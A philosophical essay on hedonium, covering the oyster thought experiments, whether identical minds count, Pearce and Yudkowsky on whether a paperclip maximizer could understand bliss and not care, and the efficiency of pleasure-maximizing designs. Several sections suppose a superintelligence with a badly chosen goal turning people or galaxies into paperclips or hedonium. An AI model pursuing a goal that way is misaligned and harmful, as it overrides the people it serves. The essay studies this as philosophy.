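Long before anyone imagined hedonium, philosophers argued about whether enough simple pleasure could make up for the loss of everything else. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would accept a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or judgment. Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates replies that he wouldn't remember past pleasure, couldn't look forward to more and wouldn't even realize he was enjoying himself now. Socrates calls this the life of a mollusc or an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer.

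In a book published in 1927, after his death, the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like life with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought that such a life, if long enough, would be better than an excellent human life. Roger Crisp gave the comparison its best-known form in 1997. In his version, part of which BLTC Research reproduces, you are a soul waiting to be born, and an angel offers you the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster, whose pleasure is like that of "floating very drunk in a warm bath". When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like, while Haydn's will still end at 77.

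If each of Haydn's years is a thousand times as pleasant as one of the oyster's, the oyster's total pleasure exceeds his after 77,000 years. Most people would still rather be Haydn, and hedonists have several ways to respond.

Some accept the result. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* says it is better to be the oyster "by orders of magnitude". A hedonist can explain our reluctance by saying that nobody can imagine 77,000 years, and that when we try, we imagine getting bored in the bath, though the oyster would never get bored. Pummer lists McTaggart among those who distrust our intuitions about large numbers.

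A hedonist could also deny that the oyster's pleasures ever add up to Haydn's. Perhaps composing a symphony is enjoyable in a way that no amount of warm bath can match, just as no number of faint sounds, heard one after another, ever becomes a loud one. This view keeps pleasure as the only good but gives up the idea that we can calculate its value by multiplying intensity by time. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, blames hedonism's decline partly on the old charge that it is a "philosophy of swine", which reduces everything of value to a single measure. A hedonist who took this view could condemn a universe of oysters, but would need to know whether the genie's tiny minds had pleasures like Haydn's or like the oyster's before condemning their universe too.

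Crisp's oyster tests whether a long life can make up for mild pleasure, but the genie's minds have the greatest pleasure possible. Plato's oyster is closer to hedonium because it has the greatest pleasures but no memory or judgment. However, Socrates has to make its life seem unattractive by describing what Protarchus would lose, and an oyster that never had a memory hasn't lost one.

In a lecture on McTaggart's oyster, Kraut (2024) argues that McTaggart overlooked a difference in rank between goods. Kraut holds that enough of the goods that only a human life can contain is better than any amount of the lower goods available to an oyster, and he thinks this view fits well with Plato and Aristotle. He also discusses Nozick's experience machine, and holds that it is better for us to live our own lives in contact with a reality outside our brains.

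If Kraut is right, and the genie's bliss is also a lower good, the genie could never make enough hedonium to equal a good human civilization. Hedonium could still be worth something. On the earlier scale from paperclips at 0 to the best future at 100, its value might approach 1 as the genie added minds but never exceed it. Kraut's view could also take a stricter form, in which even the smallest chance of enough human goods outweighs any amount of certain bliss. Hedonium's value would then make no difference in a gamble that offered such a chance, but hedonium would still be better than paperclips if those were the only two options.

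### Whether copies count

So far we have assumed that a trillion blissful minds contain a trillion times as much bliss as one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether this is true when the minds are exactly alike. If two brains are in exactly the same physical state, are there two experiences that feel the same, or one experience that both brains produce? He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification.

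The difference matters a great deal to a hedonist. In the following example, each mind's pleasure has a score of up to 100.

| Universe | Total if every copy counts | Total if identical experiences count once |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion identical minds at 100 | 100 trillion | 100 |
| A billion different minds at 60 | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| A trillion slightly different minds at 99 | 99 trillion | 99 trillion |

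The genie has made the best of these universes if every copy counts. But if identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, it has used up the universe to produce the pleasure of a single mind. Repeating the loop adds nothing either, so if the loop lasts a minute, the whole future contains one minute of bliss. A hedonist who accepted Unification would therefore reject the genie's universe and want variety, even though he valued only pleasure.

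The hedonist wouldn't need much variety, though. Any difference that can be felt, however small, makes an experience a new one. If the genie could add any combination of forty faint sounds to the bliss, it could make 2^40 different minds, or about 1.1 trillion. In the table, this reduces the pleasure by 1%. A pluralist who wanted art and discovery would be no happier with this universe than with the original. Unification gives the hedonist a reason to avoid perfect copies, but not to build anything a pluralist would recognize as a rich civilization.

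Bostrom argues for Duplication partly by considering pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no additional pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. Your own experience could also start and stop without your noticing. At 10:32 tonight, your brain might enter a state that no brain had ever been in and begin to produce experience, then stop two minutes later when it entered a state that had already occurred in another galaxy.

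Unification has even stranger results if the universe is infinite. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we did. We could never add a new experience, so our actions could cause no pleasure or pain. For a hedonist, every future would be equally bad, including hedonium and paperclips. Muehlhauser and Helm avoid this problem by using "universe" to mean only the part we can observe. A critic who wants to use Unification against the genie must also set the problem aside, and would then need a reason to ignore identical minds just because they are far away.

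Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines you lying unconscious next to a duplicate of yourself while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end every part of you is where your duplicate used to be. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout the exchange, one for each body, and that we can count them without deciding which person is which.

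Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and splitting every wire and component lengthwise, with insulation between the halves. The halves carry the same signals as before but could now work independently, so he thinks there are two minds where there was one. The genie might therefore double the amount of bliss with very thin insulation. Bostrom also argues that imperfect insulation could produce a fractional number of experiences. Some people will think that this makes counting copies absurd, but he accepts it because the underlying system changes gradually and he thinks the quantity of experience should change with it.

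One participant in an online discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises a position between the two, asking whether two identical streams of experience might both exist without being worth twice as much as one. We value some things this way. For example, a second perfect copy of a painting adds little to a museum because visitors can already see the first.

Whether a second copy of a blissful mind adds value depends on why bliss is valuable. One copy may be enough if we want the universe to contain a certain wonderful experience, as a museum contains a painting. But if we want bliss for the sake of whoever feels it, the second mind matters as much as the first. Suppose somebody in another galaxy felt exactly what you felt during the best hour of your life. It would be strange to conclude that your hour was worth only half as much, and stranger still to conclude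 that a person's agony is only half as bad because someone else is in identical agony.

Copies in separate minds aren't like one mind repeating itself. Yudkowsky objected to the replayed moment because the mind learned nothing new from it, whereas a million people who read the same novel can each learn something. The genie's minds do repeat themselves, so his objection still applies within each of them, but the other minds don't make any one of them worse off. A pluralist who values variety across the whole universe can still think the genie's version a poor one, but he would need a further argument to conclude that it is worth no more than a universe with nobody in it.

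### A mind too small to enjoy anything

The genie makes the smallest possible mind, and this may be where its universe is most likely to fail. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 essay *Hedonium's semantic problem* starts with a program that repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" while a counter labelled "happiness" goes up. Nothing in the program connects the word with happiness, so if English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would be reporting the greatest possible misery.

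Armstrong thinks real happiness needs a mind whose concepts are tied to a world, and that this takes much more machinery than people expect. If a moment of bliss includes a memory, the mind must be able to store and retrieve memories. If it includes an expectation, the mind must sometimes be wrong, or "expectation" is only a label. In an exact loop, every expectation is either always right or always wrong. He thinks the mind would have to be more complex than a human one, because it would also need a rich enough environment. He objects much less to a universe of varied, active beings who are extremely happy, though he isn't sure "hedonium" is the right word for them.

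His argument is stronger for expectations than for pleasure. A newborn baby can presumably enjoy being warm without having many concepts, and readers of the essay objected that understanding the world and feeling good may have different requirements. An animal might be as happy as a human. If so, the smallest mind capable of supreme bliss would be larger than a counter but could still be much simpler than a person.

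*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* illustrates the problem with an electrical switch whose two positions are labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Hardly anyone would care which way it was set. The reward signals in Muehlhauser and Helm's example could be no more than that. If so, the trillions of "minds" would be counterfeit hedonium, like Yudkowsky's happiness counters, and just as worthless as paperclips on everyone's view.

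## Pearce against Yudkowsky: whether pleasure is as arbitrary a goal as paperclips

If the genie's minds really feel bliss, then unlike paperclips they have experiences that feel good to them, whether or not anyone else cares. Pearce thinks this makes pleasure a different kind of goal from paperclips, and that a mind that fully understood pleasure couldn't rank paperclips above it. Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximizer could understand pleasure perfectly and keep making paperclips.

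Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for LessWrong with a user called crazy88. The FAQ used the example of Jane choosing between a hamburger and monkfish. Pearce objected that Jane would be irrational to choose the burger, because she would be discounting a cow's much stronger preference to avoid harm. One reader replied that rationality means getting what you want or believing what is true, and that neither determines what you should want. A user called pragmatist answered that if harming cows is in fact bad, a rational person ought to believe that it is.

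Yudkowsky thought he and Pearce were really arguing about moral realism, which philosophers usually take to be the view that there are objective moral facts. He attributed to Pearce the stronger view that some facts, such as how good happiness feels, would motivate every possible mind that knew them. We need to consider the two claims separately, because there could be objective moral facts that didn't motivate every mind that knew them.

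### What Pearce himself recommends

Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism seems to require a utilitronium shockwave, but he is a negative utilitarian, which means he prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness.

For now, Pearce recommends gradients of bliss, not uniform bliss. If someone's moods now range from −10 to 10, we might raise that range to 70 to 90. That person's mood could then drop from 85 to 72 when a friend fell ill, so she would still notice that something was wrong and want to help. Pearce told Yudkowsky that this change could leave most of a person's values intact, including the belief that some things in life matter more than happiness.

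Under the strictest form of negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so hedonium and a lifeless universe of paperclips would be equally good because neither contains any. A milder form gives priority to preventing suffering but also counts bliss as good, so it would rank hedonium higher. Pearce's case against the paperclip maximizer relies on bliss having some value of its own, so it fits only the milder form.

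Yudkowsky agreed that a future civilization should contain very intelligent beings who are happy most of the time, but not that they needed to be extremely happy all of the time. He had grown up reading Pearce and had once accepted constant bliss as a duty, but gave it up after deciding that nothing in the structure of the universe required it. He also pointed out a practical reason to care who was right. If every sufficiently intelligent mind would come to value bliss, an AI with a badly chosen goal might still make us blissful, but otherwise it might turn us into paperclips.

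### Whether a mind can know bliss and not care

Pearce began by describing how to create a paperclip fanatic, for example by putting electrodes in someone's reward centres. A user called Sarokrae objected that this person would really want the feeling, and would lose interest in paperclips if somebody rewired the electrodes. Yudkowsky agreed. His maximizer predicts how many paperclips each action would produce and chooses the one that would produce the most. It doesn't enjoy paperclips and needn't feel anything.

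Pearce replied that a paperclip maximizer would be missing one of the most fundamental facts about the world, the existence of consciousness. If it discovered consciousness, he argued, it might give up all its paperclips to create more bliss. He wrote that anyone who wasn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". Another reader answered that anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips "simply hasn't understood the ineffable appeal of paperclipping".

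Suppose some creature feels about paperclips as we feel about joy. If nobody could fully understand a feeling without acting on it, we would have to start making paperclips as soon as we understood this creature. A hedonist can answer that the creature's delight is what is good, and the paperclips only cause it. That seems right, and it distinguishes pleasure from paperclips. But this claim about value gives us no reason to expect a machine to change its goal.

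Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. On his account, happiness feels compelling because the feeling includes our brain's instruction to pursue it. When we imagine another mind that truly knows happiness, we imagine it receiving the same instruction. But a mind could study the instruction without obeying it, as a security researcher can read the code of a computer virus without running it.

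His main argument doesn't depend on this account of feelings. Suppose a superintelligence can do three things:

1. It can predict how many paperclips would result from any given action.
2. It can search for plans that would lead to unusually large numbers of paperclips.
3. It can work out which other minds, if somebody built them, would be good at all three tasks.

These are abilities to answer factual questions. If someone connects the answers to a machine that carries out the plan yielding the most paperclips, the result is a paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks superintelligence rules out such a goal must therefore say which of these questions a superintelligence couldn't answer.

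Pearce could say that the machine still doesn't know what bliss is like. Even if it doesn't, it could predict everything that happy people would do, so its ignorance wouldn't stop it from making paperclips. Pearce called a superintelligence "full-spectrum" if it understood experience from the inside. A user called ArisKatsaris suspected that the dispute was therefore verbal, because the two sides meant different things by "understanding". We would still have to worry about the machine even if we refused to call it fully intelligent until it shared our feelings.

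Even feeling the bliss might not change the machine's behaviour. The user Kawoomba argued that an accurate enough model of a suffering person would itself suffer, so part of the paperclip maximizer might know exactly what pain is like. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, although a simplified model might predict the person without feeling anything. But the part that suffered wouldn't control the machine's actions. Another commenter compared the machine to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which won't swerve to avoid somebody's head. If Kawoomba was right, a universe run by a paperclip maximizer could also be worse than an empty one, since the machinery might contain suffering minds.

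A user called shminux offered psychopaths as a human example, because they can understand other people's feelings without sharing them. Pearce replied that psychopaths have a cognitive deficit. Each of us seems to be at the centre of the universe, he argued, and most people partly realize that this is an illusion, but psychopaths don't. Even if this is right about psychopaths, it doesn't explain what is wrong with a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't put itself first and would melt itself down to make one more paperclip.

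Pearce's own observation that pleasure and desire can occur separately also counts against him. He pointed out that disabling the brain's dopamine system and giving opioids directly to its pleasure centres can produce bliss without any motivation. If a person can feel bliss and want nothing, feeling bliss doesn't guarantee that a mind will pursue it. Yudkowsky doubted that a mind incapable of wanting anything could be happy. If he is right, units of hedonium too simple to have desires would feel no bliss.

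Yudkowsky made much the stronger case here. Pearce himself guessed that intelligent life wouldn't inevitably converge on bliss, and said only that we didn't yet know enough to rule out inevitable convergence. But a paperclip maximizer's indifference to happiness doesn't show that happiness is no better than paperclips, because a person can know what he ought to do, such as visit his mother, and still not do it.

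### Sinhababu's argument from moral error

Several philosophers have tried to show that pleasure is objectively good, whether or not every mind would care about it. They often rely on introspection, or looking inward to see what an experience is like. Pablo's EA Forum entry *Introspective hedonism* defines the view as the claim that we can know the value of pleasure and pain directly by introspection. Despite its name, this view could be accepted by a pluralist, who thinks other things are good too. To defend hedonium as the best possible future, a hedonist must also show that nothing else is good.

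Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, tries to do this by starting from moral scepticism. His argument goes as follows:

1. Whenever people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so there is a great deal of moral error.
3. When there is so much error about a subject, we should keep only the beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
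4. Introspection is a reliable process, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
5. No other process that gives us basic moral beliefs is reliable.
6. We should therefore believe only that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that.

For the second step, he recalls the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Many societies have thought it right to exterminate their neighbours. If our own moral beliefs come from the same kinds of feelings and upbringing as theirs, we should doubt them too.

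In the fourth step, he compares pleasure with the colour of a lemon. Someone who attends to the experience of bright yellow can tell that it is bright, just as someone who attends to pleasure can tell that it is good. Other people's experiences of yellow are bright too, so he concludes that their pleasures must also be good. Utilitarianism needs this step from the goodness of one's own pleasure to the goodness of everyone's.

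Sinhababu moves from "pleasure is good" to "only pleasure is good" in the fifth step of his argument, though he says only that we should "doubt rather than deny" that other things are good. This is weaker than ordinary hedonism, and the difference could affect what we should build. Suppose some amount of matter could support 10 units of pleasure as hedonium or 7 units in a rich civilization. If there is a 10% chance that friendship and discovery would add another 40 units of value, the rich civilization has an expected value of 11 and is the better choice. Sinhababu could answer that unreliable beliefs give us no more reason to think friendship is good than to think it is bad. An equal chance of losing 40 units would bring the rich civilization back down to 7, below hedonium's 10.

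He goes further in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), where he concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing". His reasons are much the same as before, but he then builds on this conclusion with an appeal to simplicity. Every sample of water that scientists have reliably tested is H2O, so they conclude that water is H2O. Likewise, if pleasure is the only good we have reliably found, perhaps goodness simply is pleasure.

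But we can learn only about experiences through introspection, as Sinhababu himself says. If friendship or discovery had value beyond how it felt, we would miss that value. Similarly, someone who searches a beach with a metal detector will find only metal, but shouldn't conclude that the beach contains no glass. Chemists, by contrast, could have found water that wasn't H2O if there had been any, so their failure to find it is evidence that all water is H2O.

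People also agree much more about friendship than about genocide. Sinhababu answers that agreement may have an unreliable cause. Perhaps every culture teaches children to look after their elderly parents because parents do much of the teaching. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that all our beliefs about value are equally unreliable.

### Rawlette's argument from meaning

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), makes pleasure good by definition. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which the scientist can describe only by calling one good and the other bad. Rawlette thinks we get our ideas of intrinsic goodness and badness from these qualities. Without them, we might still want things, but we wouldn't know what it means for something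 to be worth wanting for its own sake.

On her view, "intrinsically good" means "having the pleasant quality", so it is true by definition that only pleasure is intrinsically good. Friendship can still be good as a cause of pleasure, but not in itself.

The usual objection comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing because we can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether it is pleasant. Rawlette replies that "good" has several meanings. A torturer's pleasure isn't good overall, because a person who enjoys torture is a danger to everybody, but it still feels good and is to that extent good in itself. She thinks it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way, and that we would wonder whether someone who did so was talking about pleasure.

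This reply supports only half of the hedonist's case. It suggests that anything pleasant must be good in some way, but she also needs it to be true that anything intrinsically good must be pleasant. Her own test doesn't support the second claim. Someone who says "a true friendship is good in itself, even apart from the pleasure it brings" may be wrong, but we wouldn't wonder whether he knew what "good" meant. Most people in the experience machine studies gave some weight to reality for its own sake, which is also an intelligible view.

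She also needs to show that one person's pleasure gives everyone else a reason to promote it. One of her arguments is that pain seems like a problem for anyone who can help, not only for the person who has it. She adds that I have no deep connection to my future self that would give me a reason to care about my own future pleasure but not yours. These are serious arguments, but a pluralist can accept them and conclude only that everyone's pleasure counts, alongside everyone's friendships.

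### Feeling good and being good

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith rejects the idea that introspection puts our belief in the value of pleasure on firmer ground than our other beliefs about value. Introspection may tell us that pleasure *feels* good, but a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can accept this and still deny that anyone has a reason to promote pleasure. To answer the nihilist, the hedonist needs something beyond introspection to connect how pleasure feels with what we ought to do.

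Rawlette supplies the connection with her definition of goodness. But as Carlsmith points out, her argument then depends on that definition, which we can't check by looking at how a hot bath feels. He gives the example of Phoebe, who has signed a notice on her door forbidding anyone to put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in one anyway, because she will have more pleasure there. Another neighbour, Wendell, judges that his own hot bath is good and that Allan has wronged Phoebe. A hedonist wants him to trust the first judgment and doubt the second, but his awareness of the bath's warmth and pleasure gives him no reason to do so.

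Sceptics raise a similar problem when they argue that evolution gave us our intuitions about value for reasons unrelated to their truth. Sinhababu accepts this argument against the value of friendship and other goods, but thinks it doesn't apply to pleasure. He argues that evolution favoured accurate introspection because animals that knew what they were experiencing would understand their surroundings better. Our belief that pleasure is good, on his account, was a by-product of that introspection.

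This explains why we might be good at noticing that sugar tastes pleasant, but not why we would be right that the pleasantness has moral value. An animal that pursues sweet fruit gets the same calories whether or not pleasure is objectively good, so natural selection could not have corrected a mistake about it. Sinhababu argues that we should keep trusting a reliable process when we apply it to a new area, as Galileo could trust his telescope when he turned it from distant objects on Earth to the moons of Jupiter. But astronomers could check what Galileo saw by building better telescopes. We have no similar way to check whether introspection detects moral value, and some people look inward and don't find any.

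Rawlette's discussion of leprosy shows how evolution could have made pain seem bad. Leprosy can destroy feeling in the hands and feet, so patients injure themselves without noticing. The surgeon Paul Brand developed gloves and socks with sensors that warned patients of dangerous pressure, but the warnings didn't motivate them enough to stop. His team then delivered pain to a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched the system off. Rawlette concludes that our minds represent danger with something really bad. A critic can accept that humans need pain that hurts, but conclude only that evolution built us to be moved by it. A paperclip maximizer could protect its own machinery using only warning sensors like Brand's, without feeling pain.

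Sinhababu also rejects the idea that moral knowledge motivates everyone who has it. He notes that people eat meat while believing it is wrong, and argues that moral beliefs can't by themselves produce new desires. So even if he has proved that pleasure is the only good, a paperclip maximizer could read the proof, agree with it and keep making paperclips. He would therefore side with Yudkowsky about the machine, although he offers the best academic argument for Pearce's theory of value.

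### If there are no moral facts

Sinhababu's argument depends on moral realism from the first step. If morality isn't objective, two cultures can disagree without either being mistaken, just as two people can disagree about whether coriander tastes good. There would then be no widespread moral error, and so no reason to give up our belief in the value of friendship. The hedonist could still care only about pleasure, but this would be one preference among others, and most people don't share it.

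Even if there are no moral facts, people can still rank outcomes by what they care about. Hedonists sometimes overlook this and argue as though their opponents would have to treat bliss and paperclips alike. Nearly everyone who cares about anything cares about joy, and nobody cares about paperclips for their own sake. But without moral facts, the critics can't say that hedonium is objectively worthless, only that they, or most people, place little value on it.

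Yudkowsky avoids the word "preference" for his own view. He thinks that "better" refers to a definite standard, which humans care about and a paperclip maximizer doesn't. By that standard, it is true that happiness is better than paperclips. The machine can know this too, but it chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips. In the 2013 discussion he wrote that giving up his old view of happiness hadn't made him indifferent between a universe of happiness and one of paperclips: "The former is still better". He may have been thinking of happy people with full lives rather than hedonium. Still, he clearly didn't believe that pleasure is as arbitrary as paperclips just because not every mind would want it.

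### What remains of the comparison

A pluralist who counts pleasure as one of several goods has the most reason to accept this difference, because hedonium contains bliss, which she already values, while paperclips contain nothing she values. Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, writes that the best possible pleasure would feel like "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love".

She could still hold that bliss is worthless in a universe without variety or truth, as on the strict conjunctive view. But Rawlette's argument counts against that view even if we reject her claim that only pleasure is good. If pleasure is good because of how it feels, it should stay good whatever else is missing, since it still feels the same. Someone who thinks that a lack of variety removes all of pleasure's value has to say that pleasure is never good in itself and only contributes to the value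 of something larger.

Uncertainty should also move her away from treating the two universes as equal. Suppose she is 90% confident in the strict conjunctive view, on which hedonium scores 0 out of 100, and 10% confident in an additive view, on which it scores 40. If she averages the scores, weighted by her confidence in each view, hedonium gets 4. Paperclips score 0 on both views, and no theory that people actually hold would give them a higher score just for being paperclips. She could rank the two universes exactly equal only if she were certain that bliss alone is worth nothing, or thought it was bad enough on some other theory to cancel out its value on the additive view.

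The charge is still fairly strong after this concession. A score of 4 means losing 96% of what the future could have been worth, and someone who hoped for art, friendship and discovery might reasonably call that a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's argument about motivation also applies to a machine that maximizes pleasure, which could fully understand why people wanted those things and still use their galaxies for hedonium.

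## The butterfly on a loop: what maximizing pleasure would build

In August 2022, a critic of hedonic utilitarianism described what a machine might build if it took over whole galaxies to maximize pleasure. If the most efficient way to produce pleasure were to simulate one excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, the machine would run that sip everywhere, over and over. The critic would rather have one mildly satisfied Socrates than an astronomical number of perfectly satisfied butterflies that each exist for a moment.

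### Why pleasure and happy lives go together now

As far as anyone knows, only humans and other animals feel pleasure today, so increasing the pleasure in the world means making somebody's life go better. Utilitarians who write about the far future therefore tend to treat "more pleasure" and "more happy lives" as the same goal. The critic's example is Nick Bostrom, who once described the aim as something like creating as many worthwhile lives as possible. Readers then picture people much like themselves in a virtual world, making friends and learning the violin.

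Better technology would break this connection. An engineer could simulate a man at the moment his girlfriend agrees to marry him, and run that moment on a loop. Simulating their years together first would use far more computing power for little extra pleasure. The engineer could also give the man no plans and no beliefs that change with the evidence. Evolution didn't design us to produce the most pleasure from a given amount of matter, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best design looked anything like a human life.

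Friendship could be one of the first things cut to save computing power. The critic compares simulated people with players of *World of Warcraft*, an online game. A hundred players who never meet need only a hundred connections to the server. If they all gather in one place, the server also has to update each player about the others, which makes 4,950 pairs, and the game starts to lag when more than about fifty are on screen. Simulated people who met would likewise have to form mental pictures of one another, and a person is much harder to represent than a tree or a rock. Simulating a thousand people, each alone on an island, might therefore take much less computing power than simulating a thousand who live together.

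A pleasure maximizer could choose the Crusoes even if each Crusoe were less happy than a villager. Suppose a Crusoe needs 10 units of computing and gets 8 units of pleasure, while a villager needs 20 and gets 10. With 1,000 units of computing, the islands would produce 800 units of pleasure and the village 500.

The comparison with the game probably exaggerates how much computing power companionship requires. A thousand people could form 499,500 pairs, but if each has five close friends, there are only 2,500 friendships to simulate. Villagers can also share their scenery, whereas every Crusoe needs an island, so small villages might take less computing power than islands. But a pleasure maximizer would keep friendship only if it produced more pleasure than the same computing power could produce in other ways, and engineers who could set a mind's happiness directly wouldn't need friends to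 raise it.

### The GDP test

A utilitarian might answer that a looped moment couldn't contain pleasure. Perhaps only a conscious being can feel pleasure, and only a being with desires and a sense of its own past and future can be conscious. If so, pleasure maximizers would have to build something like happy lives.

The critic thinks this answer misses the point, and compares pleasure with GDP. Suppose an economist says that GDP is what fundamentally matters. If you describe a country where GDP rises while everyone becomes worse off, he might reply that this could never happen. But if he admits that he would stop pursuing GDP in that case, then GDP was never what fundamentally mattered to him. The same goes for a utilitarian who would stop maximizing pleasure if it led to a universe of butterflies.

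The objection doesn't depend on how likely the butterflies are. The critic imagines a God who gives extra resources to anyone who uses them to create happy human lives. Creating human lives would then be the best way to maximize pleasure, but only because of God's tastes. A utilitarian who felt relieved to hear this would be admitting that they care about the lives themselves.

This is a good argument against people who became utilitarians because they liked the idea of a galaxy full of happy lives. It is weaker against someone who would accept the butterflies. The critic finds that view absurd but doesn't call it inconsistent, and insists only that people who hold it stop describing their ideal future as though it would contain happy people.

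Lives of friendship and achievement also fail the GDP test, since few of us would want to fill the universe with them if nobody felt anything. The test also doesn't show that pleasure outside a life is worthless. GDP that makes nobody better off is worth nothing, but the butterfly enjoys its nectar. The critic claims only that such things are "nowhere near as good as happy lives".

Utilitarians could change their theory so that pleasure counts only when it occurs in something like a human life. This would exclude the butterflies, whatever consciousness turns out to require. But the critic acknowledges that it might also exclude the pleasures of some real animals. Defenders of the change would have to say whether a moment of agony outside such a life also counts for nothing. And if pleasure needs a life around it to have value, then presumably something else about lives is worth having, which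 hedonists deny.

### Chappell's reply

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell shares many of these worries about hedonism, but replied in a comment that utilitarians don't have to be hedonists. They want to promote well-being, but can disagree about what it is. Chappell is most drawn to theories on which several things are good for us. A utilitarian who accepts such a theory can object to the butterflies because they lack most of those things. The butterfly is a problem for classical utilitarianism, which includes hedonism, but not for every theory that adds up well-being.

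Chappell also asks whether happiness matters in itself or only because it benefits individuals, who are what really matters. He calls the first view "utility fundamentalism", on which a butterfly is just a container for pleasure. He recommends the second, "welfarism", on which we want the butterfly to be happy for its own sake. Welfarists therefore need to decide whether a simulation that exists for one moment is an individual at all. If they think it is, they still have to count its pleasure.

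His more practical reply was that hedonists wouldn't really do this. He expects those who take seriously the possibility that hedonism is wrong to refuse to replace rich and happy lives with a bland universe of hedonium. One hedonist in the same discussion agreed, promising to think for a long time first. This person also wouldn't impose a future that other people working for the long term would reject, even if certain that hedonism was true. The critic conceded that it was an open question how many real people would follow the theory to the letter.

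That is reassuring about some hedonists, but it doesn't make hedonism more plausible. They hold back partly because the theory might be false. A machine built to maximize pleasure wouldn't allow for that possibility unless its designers made it do so.

### Pleasure per joule

The same hedonist didn't expect butterflies to produce the most pleasure anyway. They thought a mind's pleasure grows faster than its computing power, so the best future would contain large, interconnected minds with very rich experiences. Suppose pleasure grows as computing power raised to the power 1.5. Ten minds with 100 units of computing each would have 10,000 units of pleasure in total, while one mind with all 1,000 would have about 31,600. But nobody knows whether pleasure grows faster than computing power. If each extra unit of computing added less pleasure than the one before, many small minds would do better.

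*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman 2012) introduced the word "hedonium". It considered very efficient computers that could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy than the animals need. Let *H* be the units of pleasure per joule from hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible, and *D* the units of pain per joule from hardware designed for pain. Shulman expected *H* to equal *D* by default, because of symmetry.

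Animals may be a poor guide to how strong pleasure can be compared with pain. One serious injury can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal can improve them by nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers starting from scratch wouldn't have to copy that imbalance.

The ratio matters to a hedonist deciding whether to take risks. Suppose the choice is between a universe of paperclips and a project that will fill the universe with either hedonium or its painful counterpart, dolorium. If *H* equals *D*, the project is better when the chance of hedonium is above one half. If pain is twice as energy-efficient as pleasure, the chance has to be above two thirds.

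But Knutsson objects that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure is. He asks us to imagine a debate about whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, with fear measured in "fearons" and pride in "pridons". We couldn't answer without knowing what counted as one fearon. Some philosophers have proposed using the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure as the unit. An engineer could then build a device that went through an enormous number of these differences. Knutsson thinks some of us would feel that the device had, roughly speaking, cheated, because it wouldn't seem to feel anything very intense.

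Shulman suggests using evidence such as the choices people make and the number of neurons involved, but different kinds of evidence could give different answers. In the discussion of the butterfly, a meditator described states of intense physical pleasure that became boring after about ten minutes, which made it tempting to do something less pleasant. Judged by that choice, the state had become worse, even though the pleasure was as intense as before.

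Knutsson also points out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to make the hardware. A maximizer would have to include them, and the resources needed to set up a mind can affect how intense its pleasure should be.

### Why mild pleasure might win

Trammell (2019) argues in *The potatium shockwave* that the most efficient universe might be a mediocre one. The title seems to combine Pearce's utilitronium shockwave with Derek Parfit's phrase "muzak and potatoes", which describes lives that contain little else. Trammell imagines robots that copy themselves and spread from planet to planet making hedonium. He assumes that each extra unit of pleasure in an experience takes more resources than the one before. The robots can then produce more pleasure in total by making mediocre experiences on more planets than by making the experiences on each planet as good as possible.

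The following illustration uses invented numbers. A mind with pleasure *w* requires *w*² + 4 units of resources, and 1,000 units are available in total. Having a mind at all takes 4 units, and its pleasure takes the other *w*².

| Pleasure per mind | Cost per mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 125 | 250 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 104 | about 9.6 | about 96 |

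A mind at 10 has five times as much pleasure as a mind at 2 but takes thirteen times the resources. Each unit of pleasure takes *w* + 4/*w* in resources, where *w* is the mind's level of pleasure. This amount falls at first because the resources needed to have a mind at all are spread over more pleasure, then rises because each extra unit of pleasure takes more resources than the last. It is lowest when *w* is 2. If 10 is the greatest pleasure possible, the best universe these resources can produce is therefore full of mild contentment.

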